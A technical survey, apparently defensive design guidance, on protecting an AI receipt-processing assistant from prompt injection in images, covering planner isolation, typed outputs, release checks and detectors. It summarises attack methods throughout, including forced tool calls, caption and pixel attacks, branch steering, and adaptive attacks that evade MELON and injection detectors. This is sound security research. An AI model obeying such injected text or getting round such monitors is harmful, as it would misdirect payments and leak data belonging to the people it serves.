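Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested a use of this ranking in May. They presented the untrusted text as the result of a tool call that never took place. If models treat tool results as the least trustworthy kind of message, this should have made attacks harder. Seven models judged other models' answers in three tasks. Three attacking models searched automatically for a fixed piece of text that would win a good verdict without answering the question. Each search had seven rounds of feedback, and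 the researchers then tried the best text it found on new questions.

The mock tool call made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one, and the other 30 showed no clear difference. The effect was strongest when the judge marked answers to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded on that task when the judge's instructions were in the system prompt.

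| Model | Ordinary message | Mock tool result | Ordinary message, with warning | Mock tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

Warning the judge that the answer might contain manipulation almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4. Keeping the warning but moving the answer into a mock tool result made the attacks work again. Gros and Gleave suspect that this comes from training, since tools usually return accurate information and a model may learn to rely on it. Many of the successful attacks included a claim that an earlier check had approved the answer.

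The judges only gave verdicts on text, so the figures don't predict how often an agent would misuse its tools after reading an image. They still suggest a risk for the receipt assistant, because an assistant that opens attachments with a tool normally receives them as tool results, the position that was weak in the test.

Dongol shows why better marking can't provide a guarantee. If the marking preserves the original text, as encoding does, then for every model that obeys an instruction in plain text, there could be another that decodes the marked version and obeys it in the same way. Whether a real model does this depends on its training, whereas a planner that never receives the text doesn't need training to ignore it.

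### Extending the design to screens

In some accounting programs, an agent has no tool for preparing a repayment and has to fill in an on-screen form. It normally does this by taking a screenshot, choosing where to click, and taking another screenshot. Any screenshot may contain text written by an outsider, and the planner apparently has to see every screenshot to know where to click.

In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues showed that it doesn't. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, has a planner that writes a complete branching plan in advance, with alternatives for whatever the screen might show. Each part of the plan follows an order of observing, verifying and acting. For the repayment form, the steps would be:

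1. An isolated vision-language model describes the current screen.
2. A separate isolated call compares the description with a condition from the plan, such as "Is the repayment form open?", and returns only yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the interpreter clicks at coordinates that the vision-language model has found for the right button. If it is no, the interpreter follows another branch, which might open the form first.

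The planner doesn't see the screen or the answers. Foerster and colleagues also put routines for common situations into its standing instructions, such as how to handle a cookie banner or recover from a failed click, so that its planning could focus on the task itself.

These plans are far longer than plans for typed tools, which take named arguments and return results in a known format. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, which uses typed tools, averaged 4.9 tool calls, 3.7 branches and 52 lines of code. CaMeL-NOVA's plans for computer tasks averaged 41.1 tool calls, 39.7 branches and 213 lines. Part of the increase comes from the method, which adds an observation and a check before it acts. But even without the method, plans for computer tasks averaged 19.8 tool calls and often failed because they had no alternative when something unexpected appeared.

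A planner can easily plan for both results of a search of earlier claims, a match or no match. But a screen can show a login page, an update notice or a form whose buttons have moved since last week. The planner has to write a response to each possibility in advance, and about half the steps in a typical plan are fallbacks that never run.

Control-flow integrity still holds, since the interpreter takes no action outside the plan, but the actions are harder to check. The call `prepare_repayment` has a fixed meaning, and a policy can compare its amount and account with the company's records, whereas a click at given coordinates could save the form or delete it, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their tests without CaMeL's policies. They also found that false answers from the vision-language model could send the program down a harmful branch of its own plan, an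 attack they call branch steering. If the accounting program offers a typed tool, the receipt assistant should use it instead of clicking.

### How private data can still leak

A plan can also include an action that leaks private data if the reader is manipulated. Suppose the finance office wants to send each claimant a friendly reply. Under the plan, a reader drafts the reply from the receipt and the office's private notes on the claimant, and the interpreter emails the draft. An instruction on the receipt can make the reader copy the notes into the draft. The interpreter then sends the notes to the claimant while following the plan exactly.

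Dongol models almost this case, with an email in place of the receipt, and proves that a two-model agent without tags leaks the notes. The proof uses the same kind of reference agent as the invoice example. An injection counts as a leak only if it lets the attacker tell apart secrets that they couldn't have told apart with any message to the reference agent. If an assistant may send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar is therefore not a leak. An injection that obtains the notes is a leak, because an honest reader would never have quoted them.

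The interpreter closes this leak by tagging data. It tags the notes as private and the email as public, and it tags any answer from the reader as private if any of the reader's inputs was private. Before sending a message to an outsider, it checks the tag and refuses if the content is private. Dongol proves that the agent is then secure no matter how the reader behaves. However, the interpreter also refuses the honest reply, because it came from the same private inputs. The notes can still leak if the attacker sees the content of refused messages, for example in a public error log.

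Even with tags, an agent can leak information through its choice of message. In an agent that Dongol calls Tagged Branch, the plan sends the outsider a 1 or a 0, depending on the reader's answer. Both digits are public, so the tag check passes. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the notes, the digit reveals something about them. CaMeL's strict mode, which Dongol does not model, should close this gap because it also tags a value according to the conditions that led to it. Costa and colleagues left a similar gap in FIDES because they judged that closing it would block too many useful tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that CaMeL has no general proof that its tracking catches every such flow, and gives examples of leaks.

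The receipt plan avoids these leaks without relying on tags. Its readers receive only an image and a fixed question, so their answers cannot depend on private notes, and the plan never sends anything to a claimant.

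## What the image reader may send back

In the plan for the week's receipts, the image reader returns 48.00 and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planner. Other jobs need more from an image, such as the name of a hotel or the full text of a foreign bill. Some planners also choose each step after receiving the result of the previous one. The safety of passing those results to the planner depends on the form of the reader's answer.

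The planner may receive free text such as a caption, a typed value such as an amount or a date, or only an opaque reference.

| Return channel | What the planner learns | What an attacker can convey to the planner | Tasks that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Everything the reader wrote | Any message that fits, including instructions | Nearly all |
| Typed value | One value from a set fixed in advance | A false value from that set | Those whose possible answers somebody can list or bound beforehand |
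| Opaque reference | That a result exists under a certain name | Almost nothing, apart from whether the call worked | Storing, moving and displaying text, but not choosing actions by its content |

### An image can dictate the reader's words

Free text from the reader is not safe for the planner to read, because the sender of an image can choose the reader's words. *Repeat-After-Me* demonstrated this in September 2026. Earlier attacks mostly described the attacker's goal and left the model to work out how to achieve it, even though the user had asked for something else. The researchers added a line at the top of the image telling the model how to begin its response. This instruction hardly conflicts with the user's request, because the model can follow it and still answer the question. Before any tuning, the added line raised the average success rate for forced tool calls across six models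 from 8.7 to 31.7 per cent. An automated search then reworded the line, using up to 1,600 queries to the target model for each task.

Each of the two main scenarios had 100 tasks, built from questions about scanned documents. In one, the model's standing instructions contained invented personal details and an order not to reveal them. An attack succeeded if the response included the detail the attacker wanted. In the other, the model had a tool it was supposed to use only if the user's request required it. An attack succeeded only if the model called the right function with exactly the attacker's arguments.

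| Model | Private detail revealed (%) | Exact tool call made (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82 | 85 |

Telling GPT-5.5 to use tools only when the user's own message asked for them lowered the attack's success rate only from 47 to 46 per cent. An attacker doesn't always need access to the target model. Of the images that forced a tool call from Claude Opus 4.7, 43 per cent also worked on GPT-5.5 and 46 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may resist better, but an attacker could still prepare a receipt on one model and send it to a company that uses another.

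Neither attack would do direct damage through an isolated image reader, which has no secrets or tools. They are still worrying because an image that can make a model produce an exact tool call can probably make a reader produce any short sentence. Developers should therefore treat the reader's free-text answers as if the sender of the image had written them.

The researchers also simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent, connected to a public chat channel. Attacks using text messages alone never worked on GPT-5.5, but attacks combining a message with an image succeeded in 90 of 100 cases. This is a good reason to give the image reader the receipt without the covering email.

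### From caption to instruction

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when an attacker controls the caption that one model sends to another. In their web agents, a small captioning model described the pictures on a page for GPT-4o, which chose the actions. The researchers changed the pixels of one product image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the captioner would write the attacker's text. This text sometimes pushed the agent towards an action and sometimes only misdescribed the product.

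The attacker's text appeared in 92 per cent of captions, and GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in 31 per cent of tasks, even though it could also see the page itself. Having another model paraphrase the text first lowered that rate only to 27.5 per cent. A good paraphrase preserves the meaning of any instructions in the text.

Wu and colleagues computed the pixel changes from the captioner's published weights. *CaptionFool* (2026) reports that changing only 7 of 577 image patches made captioning models produce captions the attacker chose 94 to 96 per cent of the time. Three methods based on pixel changes never exceeded a 10 per cent success rate against the six larger models in *Repeat-After-Me*. A small open captioner is therefore a poor choice for an image reader that returns free text, even though it is cheap and can run on the company's own machines.

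Filters often miss instructions that arrive in the image reader's messages. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), injections in messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time, and filters on the system's outside inputs never inspected those messages. A developer could add a filter between the reader and the planner, but *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) explains why it can't be guaranteed to catch every injection. Fixed rules can check a message with a declared structure, but judging what a paragraph means requires another language model, which an attacker can also mislead.

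### Answers that have no room for a sentence

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) sets out which answers a planner can safely read: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes or no, and items from a list that the developer has vetted. A reader can return several of these at once in an array with a small maximum length. The planner must receive any other text as an opaque reference, so that it never reads the text itself.

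A reader that obeys an attacker will ignore a request to keep to the form, so something outside the model has to enforce it. Jacob and colleagues use structured outputs, a feature of most commercial model services that restricts a response to a declared format. *SPA* (2026) does the same for its isolated model and also tells it to return an explicit failure value if it cannot complete the task. The receipt form needs such a value too, because otherwise a reader with a blurred photograph would have to invent an amount. The interpreter should also parse every answer itself, in case the model service makes a mistake.

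Jacob and colleagues first posted the method in September 2025. In a 2026 revision, they compare ordinary agents with protected ones on three jobs.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary (%) | Tasks completed, protected (%) | Attacks succeeding, ordinary (%) | Attacks succeeding, protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0 |
| Arranging meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
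| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0 |

For the shopping agent, an isolated model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on its relevance. The agent receives the median scores and the number of reviews, so one malicious review has little influence. For the meetings agent, the isolated model converts the other person's emails into a list of standard time slots. That person's description of the meeting goes into the calendar as an opaque reference, and the agent never reads the description.

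Bug reports are harder to reduce to a form. The isolated model returns the type of bug, file numbers and line numbers, but much of what helps a programmer is in the reporter's explanation. Jacob and colleagues recover some of this by offering a choice of plans. A planner that hasn't read the report writes three repair plans in ordinary language, and a model that has read it returns the number of the best one. The attacker may influence the choice but cannot change the plans. The receipt assistant could use the same method to choose among replies that the finance office has written in advance.

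*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) applies typed answers to web pages. Its system substitutes labelled placeholders for everything on a page that outsiders may have written. The agent can ask an isolated model about any placeholder by giving its label, a question and an answer type. The answer can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date or an item from a list. Each number needs a minimum and a maximum, and a list can have at most ten items. The agent may ask at most five questions about each placeholder during a task.

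The isolated model writes a few sentences of reasoning before its answer. The system withholds the reasoning, because it is free text, and passes on the answer only if it fits the declared type. Logging the reasoning and later letting the planner read the log would undo this protection.

On ten purpose-built websites, three agent models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. To test security, Nikolić and colleagues strengthened an existing set of attacks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The attacks succeeded 17 per cent of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4, 8 per cent with a defensive prompt and never with masking. When the researchers wrongly labelled one untrusted element as trusted, the rate with masking rose to 6 per cent. Elements of a web page can be difficult to label correctly, but an emailed receipt is simple to label because the whole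 image is untrusted.

These agents read each typed answer before choosing what to do next, so their guarantee is weaker than a fixed plan's. None of the attacker's wording reaches the agent, but a false "yes" can lead it to take an action it otherwise wouldn't have. The receipt plan keeps the stronger guarantee because its planner never reads the typed values.

### How much a receipt form can carry

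Computer security has a long tradition of measuring hidden channels by their capacity, as *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) recounts. The same measure works for the reader's answers. A field with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits, and the capacities of separate fields add up. Suppose the reader fills in four fields for each receipt:

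| Field | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Category of expense | 8 | 3.0 |
| Date within the past year | 365 | 8.5 |
| Amount, in whole cents up to 500 euros | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| Whether the receipt is legible | 2 | 1.0 |
| Whole form | 292,000,000 | 28.1 |

A caption of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 100,000, or about 1,660 bits, which is 59 times as much as the form can carry. An instruction of 15 tokens needs at most 250 bits, so it fits easily in the caption but not in the form.

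Limiting how much the image reader can send back is not enough, because even a single bit can be dangerous if one of the two options is itself an instruction. Jacob and colleagues therefore require the developer to vet every item on a list of options. The danger is easy to overlook when software compiles the list. If the options are hotel names copied from earlier claims, an attacker can write a sentence in place of the hotel name on one receipt, then use the next receipt to get the reader to select it.

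Numbers need limits for a similar reason. Any text can be written as a very long number, so a whole-number field without a maximum could, in principle, carry text of any length. The planner would have to decode the number to be misled by it, which is unlikely but easy to rule out. Storing money as whole cents also avoids the long string of decimal places that a decimal field might accept.

Long lists and repeated questions let the image reader send back more information. One choice from a list of 100,000 words carries as much information as one token, and a hundred such choices carry as much as the caption. Even a well-meaning planner could create this problem. If it needs a shop's name but can get only typed answers, it may ask for the name one letter at a time and assemble it in its own context. Nikolić and colleagues tell their agent not to do this, and their limits help to enforce the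 rule. Five choices from ten options allow 100,000 combinations, equivalent to one token. However, the ten-option limit doesn't apply to numbers, because the agent sets their range itself.

The totals also grow with the number of receipts, and forty receipts can carry about 1,125 bits between them. This matters little in the receipt plan, where each amount goes into its own repayment and no model reads the forty answers as a sequence. If a planner did read them all, the system would need a limit on the bits returned over the whole task as well as for each image. The time a reader takes and the way it fails can also carry information, so the interpreter should use one time limit for every image and replace all error messages with the same failure value.

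None of this prevents a false amount. The form has to accept any true total within the range, so it also accepts false ones. The 500-euro maximum limits the loss on one receipt, and later checks can test whether the amount is plausible. Jacob and colleagues treat this kind of deception as a separate problem from prompt injection, so the zeros in their results don't cover it.

### When the task needs the image's own words

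Some tasks need text that nobody can list in advance. Suppose the finance office wants the full wording of every hotel bill in its archive. An opaque reference is enough, and the plan needs only two lines:

```
text = ask_reader(image, "Transcribe the bill.", form="text")
save_to_archive(claimant, text)
```

The planner handles only the name `text`. If the bill is in Japanese, another isolated model can translate it, and the translation becomes a second reference. An instruction written on the bill may corrupt the transcription or translation, but it cannot reach the planner.

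A programming language can enforce the separation. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a wrapper around a piece of text lets code transform the text but not send it anywhere. Printing the text for the agent produces only a row of asterisks, though the real text can appear on the user's screen. The wrapper is meant to keep secrets from an untrusted planner, but a similar one could keep an outsider's words from a trusted planner.

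An opaque reference protects only the planner, because whatever later opens the text receives all of it. If the assistant searches the archive next month and reads an old bill in its main context, the injection takes effect then. The archive must therefore store the provenance tag with the text. Ordinary software can be vulnerable too. Some spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so a tool that exports the archive should mark every transcription as plain text.

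The reader can sometimes avoid sending back text even when a task seems to need it. To identify which hotel issued a bill, it can choose from the company's own list of 400 hotels, plus a "none of these" option. That choice carries under 9 bits, and the name the planner sees comes from the company's list. An invoice number is riskier because twenty letters and digits can carry 103 bits, enough for a few words run together. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a username that contains a message to the model, `stefan_i_am_the_right_person`. The interpreter can compare an invoice number with earlier ones, so that the planner sees only whether it matches.

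The planner has to read the text itself if the next step depends on its contents and nobody can list the possibilities in advance. A claimant might photograph a handwritten note explaining that two people shared a room, one has already been repaid and the remaining money should go to a third person. The image reader could sort such notes into a few known types, with "other" for any that don't fit, but the planner can't decide how to handle an "other" note without reading it.

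*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise for this kind of task, also on software bugs. One agent reads the bug report and sends hints of at most 100 characters to another agent, which repairs the code without seeing the report. A third model screens the hints for instructions. With GPT-5.2, the pair fixed 62.5 per cent of the bugs, against 61.2 per cent for an undefended agent, and the success rate of standard attacks fell from 97.0 per cent to zero. The comparison with the 23 points lost under typed values is rough, because the two studies used different selections of bugs, but it suggests that allowing even a few words helps a lot with bug repair.

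Those few words also remove the guarantee. A hundred characters can carry about 650 bits, and when the researchers designed an attack for this defence, the reading agent copied the attacker's hint every time. Malicious hints got past the screening model in 57 of 232 tasks, and the second agent carried out the harmful action in 11, or 4.7 per cent of all tasks. None of the 11 attacks worked again in five repeats, so chance played a large part, but an attacker who can keep sending receipts can keep trying. Attacks succeeded more often with longer hints, which also made the agent more useful.

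Nikolić and colleagues instead asked the user for approval. Of the 41 types of GitLab task they tested, four were impossible with typed answers. Three of these only required reporting a contributor's name or email address to the user, so the agent could have used an opaque reference to display the text without reading it. The fourth, changing a website's title in its code, required the agent to work with the contents of a file. In all four cases, the system showed the user the agent's question, the original content and the proposed answer, and gave the agent the text only after the user approved it. This brought the success rate back to that of the undefended agent, but it relied on the user to recognise a malicious answer.

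*The LLMbda Calculus* points out that security reviewers should examine deliberate exceptions of this kind. The exception is less dangerous if the planner loses access to consequential tools when it reads the text, much as FIDES blocks payments from an untrusted context. For the handwritten note, the assistant could start a separate planner that can read the note but cannot prepare repayments, send email or look up bank details. This planner would draft a proposal for the employee, who could then make a new request in their own words.

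## Deciding whether a result may be released

When an image reader returns an answer, the interpreter applies a release check before any other part of the system can use the answer. Designers often say that the check should pass only "safe" results, but "safe" can mean that a result contains no instruction, that it is true, or that the system may use it for the purpose in the plan.

A result can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. A total of 480 euros from an altered receipt contains no instruction, and the plan allows it in the amount field, but it is false. An accurate transcription of a hotel bill may include an attacker's instruction, which is harmless in an archive but dangerous if a model with tools reads it. Even if a bank account number printed on an invoice is genuine, the assistant should not pay into it, because account numbers have to come from the company's records.

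### Five checks in order

For a receipt, the release check can consist of five tests, run in this order:

| Check | Example | What a pass means | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The total is a whole number of cents | The answer has no room for a sentence | Exact rule |
| Range | The total is at most 500 euros and the date is within the past year | The value is not absurd | Exact rule, with limits that people choose |
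| Trusted records | The claimant travelled on that date and has no matching earlier claim | Evidence outside the sender's control fits the value | Exact comparison, but the records may be incomplete |
| Provenance | A value from an image may fill the amount field but not the account field | The policy permits this use | Exact rule |
| Injection detector | A model finds no sign of an attack in the image or the answer | An attack is less likely | Statistical guess |

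Ordinary code can run the first four checks almost instantly and gives the same result every time. The detector runs last, and a pass from it should never override an earlier failure or change a provenance tag from untrusted to trusted. Otherwise, an attacker who fooled the detector would also get past the provenance rule.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports relying on code where possible. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended systems, changing its strategy after each response. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was ordinary code that checked each response before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured code, which can search for a known secret but can't recognise every possible instruction.

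The checks on form and range are also less effective if a model enforces them. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) had a model state in advance what data it expected from a tool, in what format and within what limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. The model then extracted only the matching data from the tool's output. With gpt-oss-120b, this lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 26.5 to 4.5 per cent. The attack still sometimes succeeded, which is a reason to have the interpreter enforce these checks instead.

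Comparison with trusted records is the only exact check that gives much evidence of whether a plausible value is true. For example, a taxi receipt dated the day of the claimant's interview is more believable than one dated a month later. Agreement between two vision models is weaker evidence, because the same forged receipt can mislead both.

The provenance check depends on how the system will use the value. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's policy for sending email as requiring that the recipients come from the user and all have permission to read the contents. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker could leave the recipient unchanged and add a phishing advertisement to the body. The objection is fair for email, where the body can hold any text, but in a repayment the sender can control only an amount, which has a maximum.

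### What happens after a failure

The interpreter can reject a result, have a new reader examine the image, restrict how the system may use the result, or hold it for a person to review. An answer in the wrong form justifies a second reading, since the first reader may have made a mistake. But the interpreter shouldn't keep requesting readings until one passes. If an image produces a false total that passes the checks in one reading out of ten, and the readings are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in five readings is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

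The interpreter should hold a total above 500 euros or a date that doesn't match the claimant's trip, instead of rejecting it, because the flight may still be genuine. If the provenance check fails, restricting how the result is used is often enough. For example, the employee can see an invoice's account number on the screen, but the interpreter will not put it into a payment. The interpreter can reject results that the task can do without, or files that still produce nothing usable after a second reading.

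### Instructions that an agent should heed

Rejecting every image that contains an instruction would block many ordinary receipts, which often say things like "keep this receipt" or "pay within 30 days". Some of these instructions matter. An assistant that ignored "void" or "copy, not valid for reimbursement" would repay expenses that it shouldn't.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested whether agents that edit pictures or control robots follow text in images. They added a line of text to each image. Some lines were helpful, such as a copyright notice or a warning that a microwave oven was out of use. Others were misleading, such as an order to make an offensive edit or drop an object. An agent counted as following the text if its plan moved closer to what the text called for than to what the user had requested.

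Their defence uses three calls to a model. An observation agent transcribes every instruction and symbol in the image. A judgment agent compares them with the user's request and with safety rules for the setting, and labels each one helpful or misleading. A third agent makes the plan, following those labelled helpful and ignoring the rest. The table shows the results for picture editing with GPT-4o. The "strongest wording" is the one that misled the undefended agent most often.

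| Defence | Misleading signs followed, plain wording (%) | Helpful signs followed, plain wording (%) | Misleading signs followed, strongest wording (%) | Helpful signs followed, strongest wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 55.9 | 28.7 | 53.3 |
| Remove every instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observe, then judge | 1.1 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 86.0 |

Removing every instruction stopped all the attacks but also hid every warning. With the four commercial models in the study, observing and then judging kept over 95 per cent of the helpful signs, and the agents followed at most about 3 per cent of the misleading ones. The three open models resisted misleading signs equally well but followed fewer of the helpful ones (90 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, 91 per cent for InternVL3 and 38 per cent for DeepSeek-VL).

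Both steps were necessary. With the observation agent alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 36.0 per cent of misleading signs, up from 5.5 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 29.1 per cent, up from 11.5 per cent. A transcription carries the same risk as a written summary.

The defence has a serious weakness for an assistant that handles money. When the judgment agent labels a sign helpful, the third agent sets aside the user's request and follows the sign, so one wrong verdict gives the sender control. The receipt assistant can use the same idea more safely by letting a warning stop a repayment but never start an action. The image reader would answer yes or no to whether the receipt is marked as void or as a copy. A yes would hold the claim, so a sender who abused this check would only delay their own repayment.

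### Whether the detector understood the image

An injection detector needs to know what the user asked for, because the same words can be helpful in one task and harmful in another. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested whether vision-language models take the user's request into account. They gave each model 9,954 pairs of user instructions and web page screenshots. For each pair, the model had to decide whether text on the page conflicted with the instruction and mark where that text was.

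Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout scored almost the same on a standard measure of detection, at 0.752 and 0.751. But Qwen both detected and correctly located 42.6 per cent of the attacks, and Llama only 4.7 per cent. Llama often gave the right verdict while pointing at an unrelated part of the page. In another test, Lee and Choi took attacks that a model had detected and rewrote the user's instruction to ask for exactly what the text on the page said. GPT-5.6-luna changed its verdict to harmless in 99.9 per cent of cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 58.7 per cent. It often seemed to react to text that looked like a command, whether or not the user wanted it. A finance office testing a detector should therefore include genuine receipts with stamps and orders on them, and check which words triggered each alarm.

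AgentWatcher gives the detecting model written rules to make such judgments easier to inspect. Under one rule, instructions necessary for the user's task are not injections. The system first finds the passages that most influenced the agent's proposed action, and a second model then applies the rules to those passages. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rates of two standard attacks from 22 per cent each to 1 per cent and zero, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 73 per cent to 71. But the rules only guide the model's reasoning, so the verdict is still a statistical guess. Wang and colleagues also suggest a rule that accepts instructions from a source the user has named, such as an email from Alice. That rule would be a mistake here, because the employee names the claimants' emails as the source of the receipts.

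### Purifying the pixels

An attack made of tiny pixel changes contains no text for an observation agent to transcribe. Purification is meant to destroy the changes before the model sees the image. Chang and colleagues tested two methods that need little computation. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and reducing the colour depth to 4 bits leaves 16 brightness levels per colour channel instead of 256. If those levels are 17 units apart, raising a pixel from 119 to 125 has no effect, because both values round to 119.

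The attacker in this test had full access to an open Qwen model and could change each colour value by up to 16 units out of 255. Without a defence, 94.2 per cent of the misleading attacks succeeded. JPEG compression reduced this to 3.6 per cent and the lower colour depth to 2.9 per cent, while observing and judging reduced it only to 56.2 per cent. When the researchers optimised the changes to survive JPEG compression, the success rate against that defence rose to 8.0 per cent.

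A more powerful method adds random noise to the image, then reconstructs it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that this stopped every attack they tried on four vision-language models. But it also destroyed small print. Qwen2-VL's score on a document-reading test fell from 93.3 to 14.0, which would make the method useless for receipts.

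JPEG compression and lower colour depth take little enough compute to apply to every receipt, provided that they run before the system computes the image's hash and that the reader can still handle faded print. They don't remove an instruction in ordinary lettering, because a purifier that leaves the total legible also leaves the instruction legible.

### Erasing unusual activity inside the model

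Nguyen and colleagues' own defence, AVERT, looks for the attack in the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. It does not alter the image. Each attention layer has many parallel parts called heads. In each head, an image token has a value vector v, which holds the information text tokens can draw from that image token. Pixel attacks tend to push these vectors in directions that are rare for ordinary images.

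To find those directions, AVERT compares the image with averages from 273 clean images. For a direction u in a given head, it computes

λ(u) = uᵀC(x)u / uᵀBu

Here C(x) describes how much activity image x produces in each direction, and B describes the same for clean images. A large λ means the activity in that direction is far above normal. AVERT collects the most unusual directions, together with the shift in the head's average output, in a matrix W. It can then remove them from every image token by replacing v with (I − WWᵀ)v.

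Removing these directions from every image would also remove useful detail, so AVERT first lets the model answer and then runs two tests on the answer. The first measures how much less likely the answer becomes when the directions are removed. The second measures how likely the answer remains when an unrelated question, such as "What is the capital of France?", replaces the user's. In one example, an attacked image made the model describe zebras regardless of the question. The answer scored 5.91 on the first test, above the threshold of 3.59, and also failed the second. AVERT therefore generated a new answer without the unusual directions.

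The table compares AVERT on Qwen2-VL with diffusion purification and with a method that masks the 5 per cent of image tokens that most influence the output.

| Defence | Attacks succeeding (%) | Score for reading documents | Score for reading text in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 93.3 | 84.0 |
| Diffusion purification | 0.0 | 14.0 | 40.5 |
| Masking influential tokens | 1.8 | 85.0 | 72.4 |
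| AVERT | 0.6 | 92.6 | 82.6 |

Across all four models, AVERT lowered average attack success from 86–90 per cent to at most 0.6 per cent. It flagged about 5 per cent of the answers to clean images. On attacked images, the regenerated answer properly addressed the user's question in only 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The interpreter should therefore treat AVERT's alarm as a reason to hold a receipt, and not put the regenerated total into a repayment.

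Nguyen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how AVERT worked. When these attackers designed images to survive the removal step, 23 to 26 per cent succeeded. When they designed images to evade both tests as well, at most 15 per cent succeeded. These tests used only 60 images on one model. AVERT also needs access to the model's internal activations, so a company that uses a commercial model through its API can't install it. Nguyen and colleagues tested it only on attacks that alter pixels, so other checks have to cover printed instructions.

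### Watching for a tool call

A different test is to show the suspicious content to a model and see what it does. Yu and colleagues do this with a module called CheckTool. If the model tries to call a tool, CheckTool either rejects the content or has a model delete the words that triggered the call. The receipt assistant could test the transcription of a hotel bill this way, giving the test model dummy tools that have no effect, before any model with real tools reads it.

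CheckTool alone reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on gpt-oss-120b from 26.5 to 2.4 per cent, and combining it with the extraction of expected data reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. However, when there was no attack, the two modules lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 61.9 to 48.5 per cent, and from 83.5 to 45.4 per cent with Qwen3-32B. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning more often mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted information the task needed. Holding the suspicious text for a person to review would avoid that damage.

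The experiments used only text and a fixed set of attacks. Yu and colleagues also point out that the test misses false values, such as a wrong payment address, because the agent still calls only the tool it was supposed to use. A false total on a receipt passes the test for the same reason.

### Attackers who adapt

A separate detector can catch attacks that get past the model doing the work. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on web pages containing prompt injections, mostly collected from real websites. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it recognised the attack when separately asked to look for one. But the test used fixed injections, and a real attacker can change one that fails.

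Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers used automated methods that propose an attack, score it against the defence and revise the most promising attempts, and they also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

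Four of the defences were detectors that screen text for injections. The automated search succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary workplace rules, such as a note that a certain change requires a log entry. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless documents. Stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

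The same study broke MELON, a defence similar to the tool-call test. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search succeeded 76 per cent of the time even when the attacker didn't know about MELON. When the attacker knew how it worked, the search found instructions that took effect only during the real task, and the rate rose to 95 per cent. An attacker could probably defeat CheckTool in a similar way. Such attacks no longer require much expertise. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that AI coding assistants could read the code of three defences, including MELON, and write attacks that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60 percentage points.

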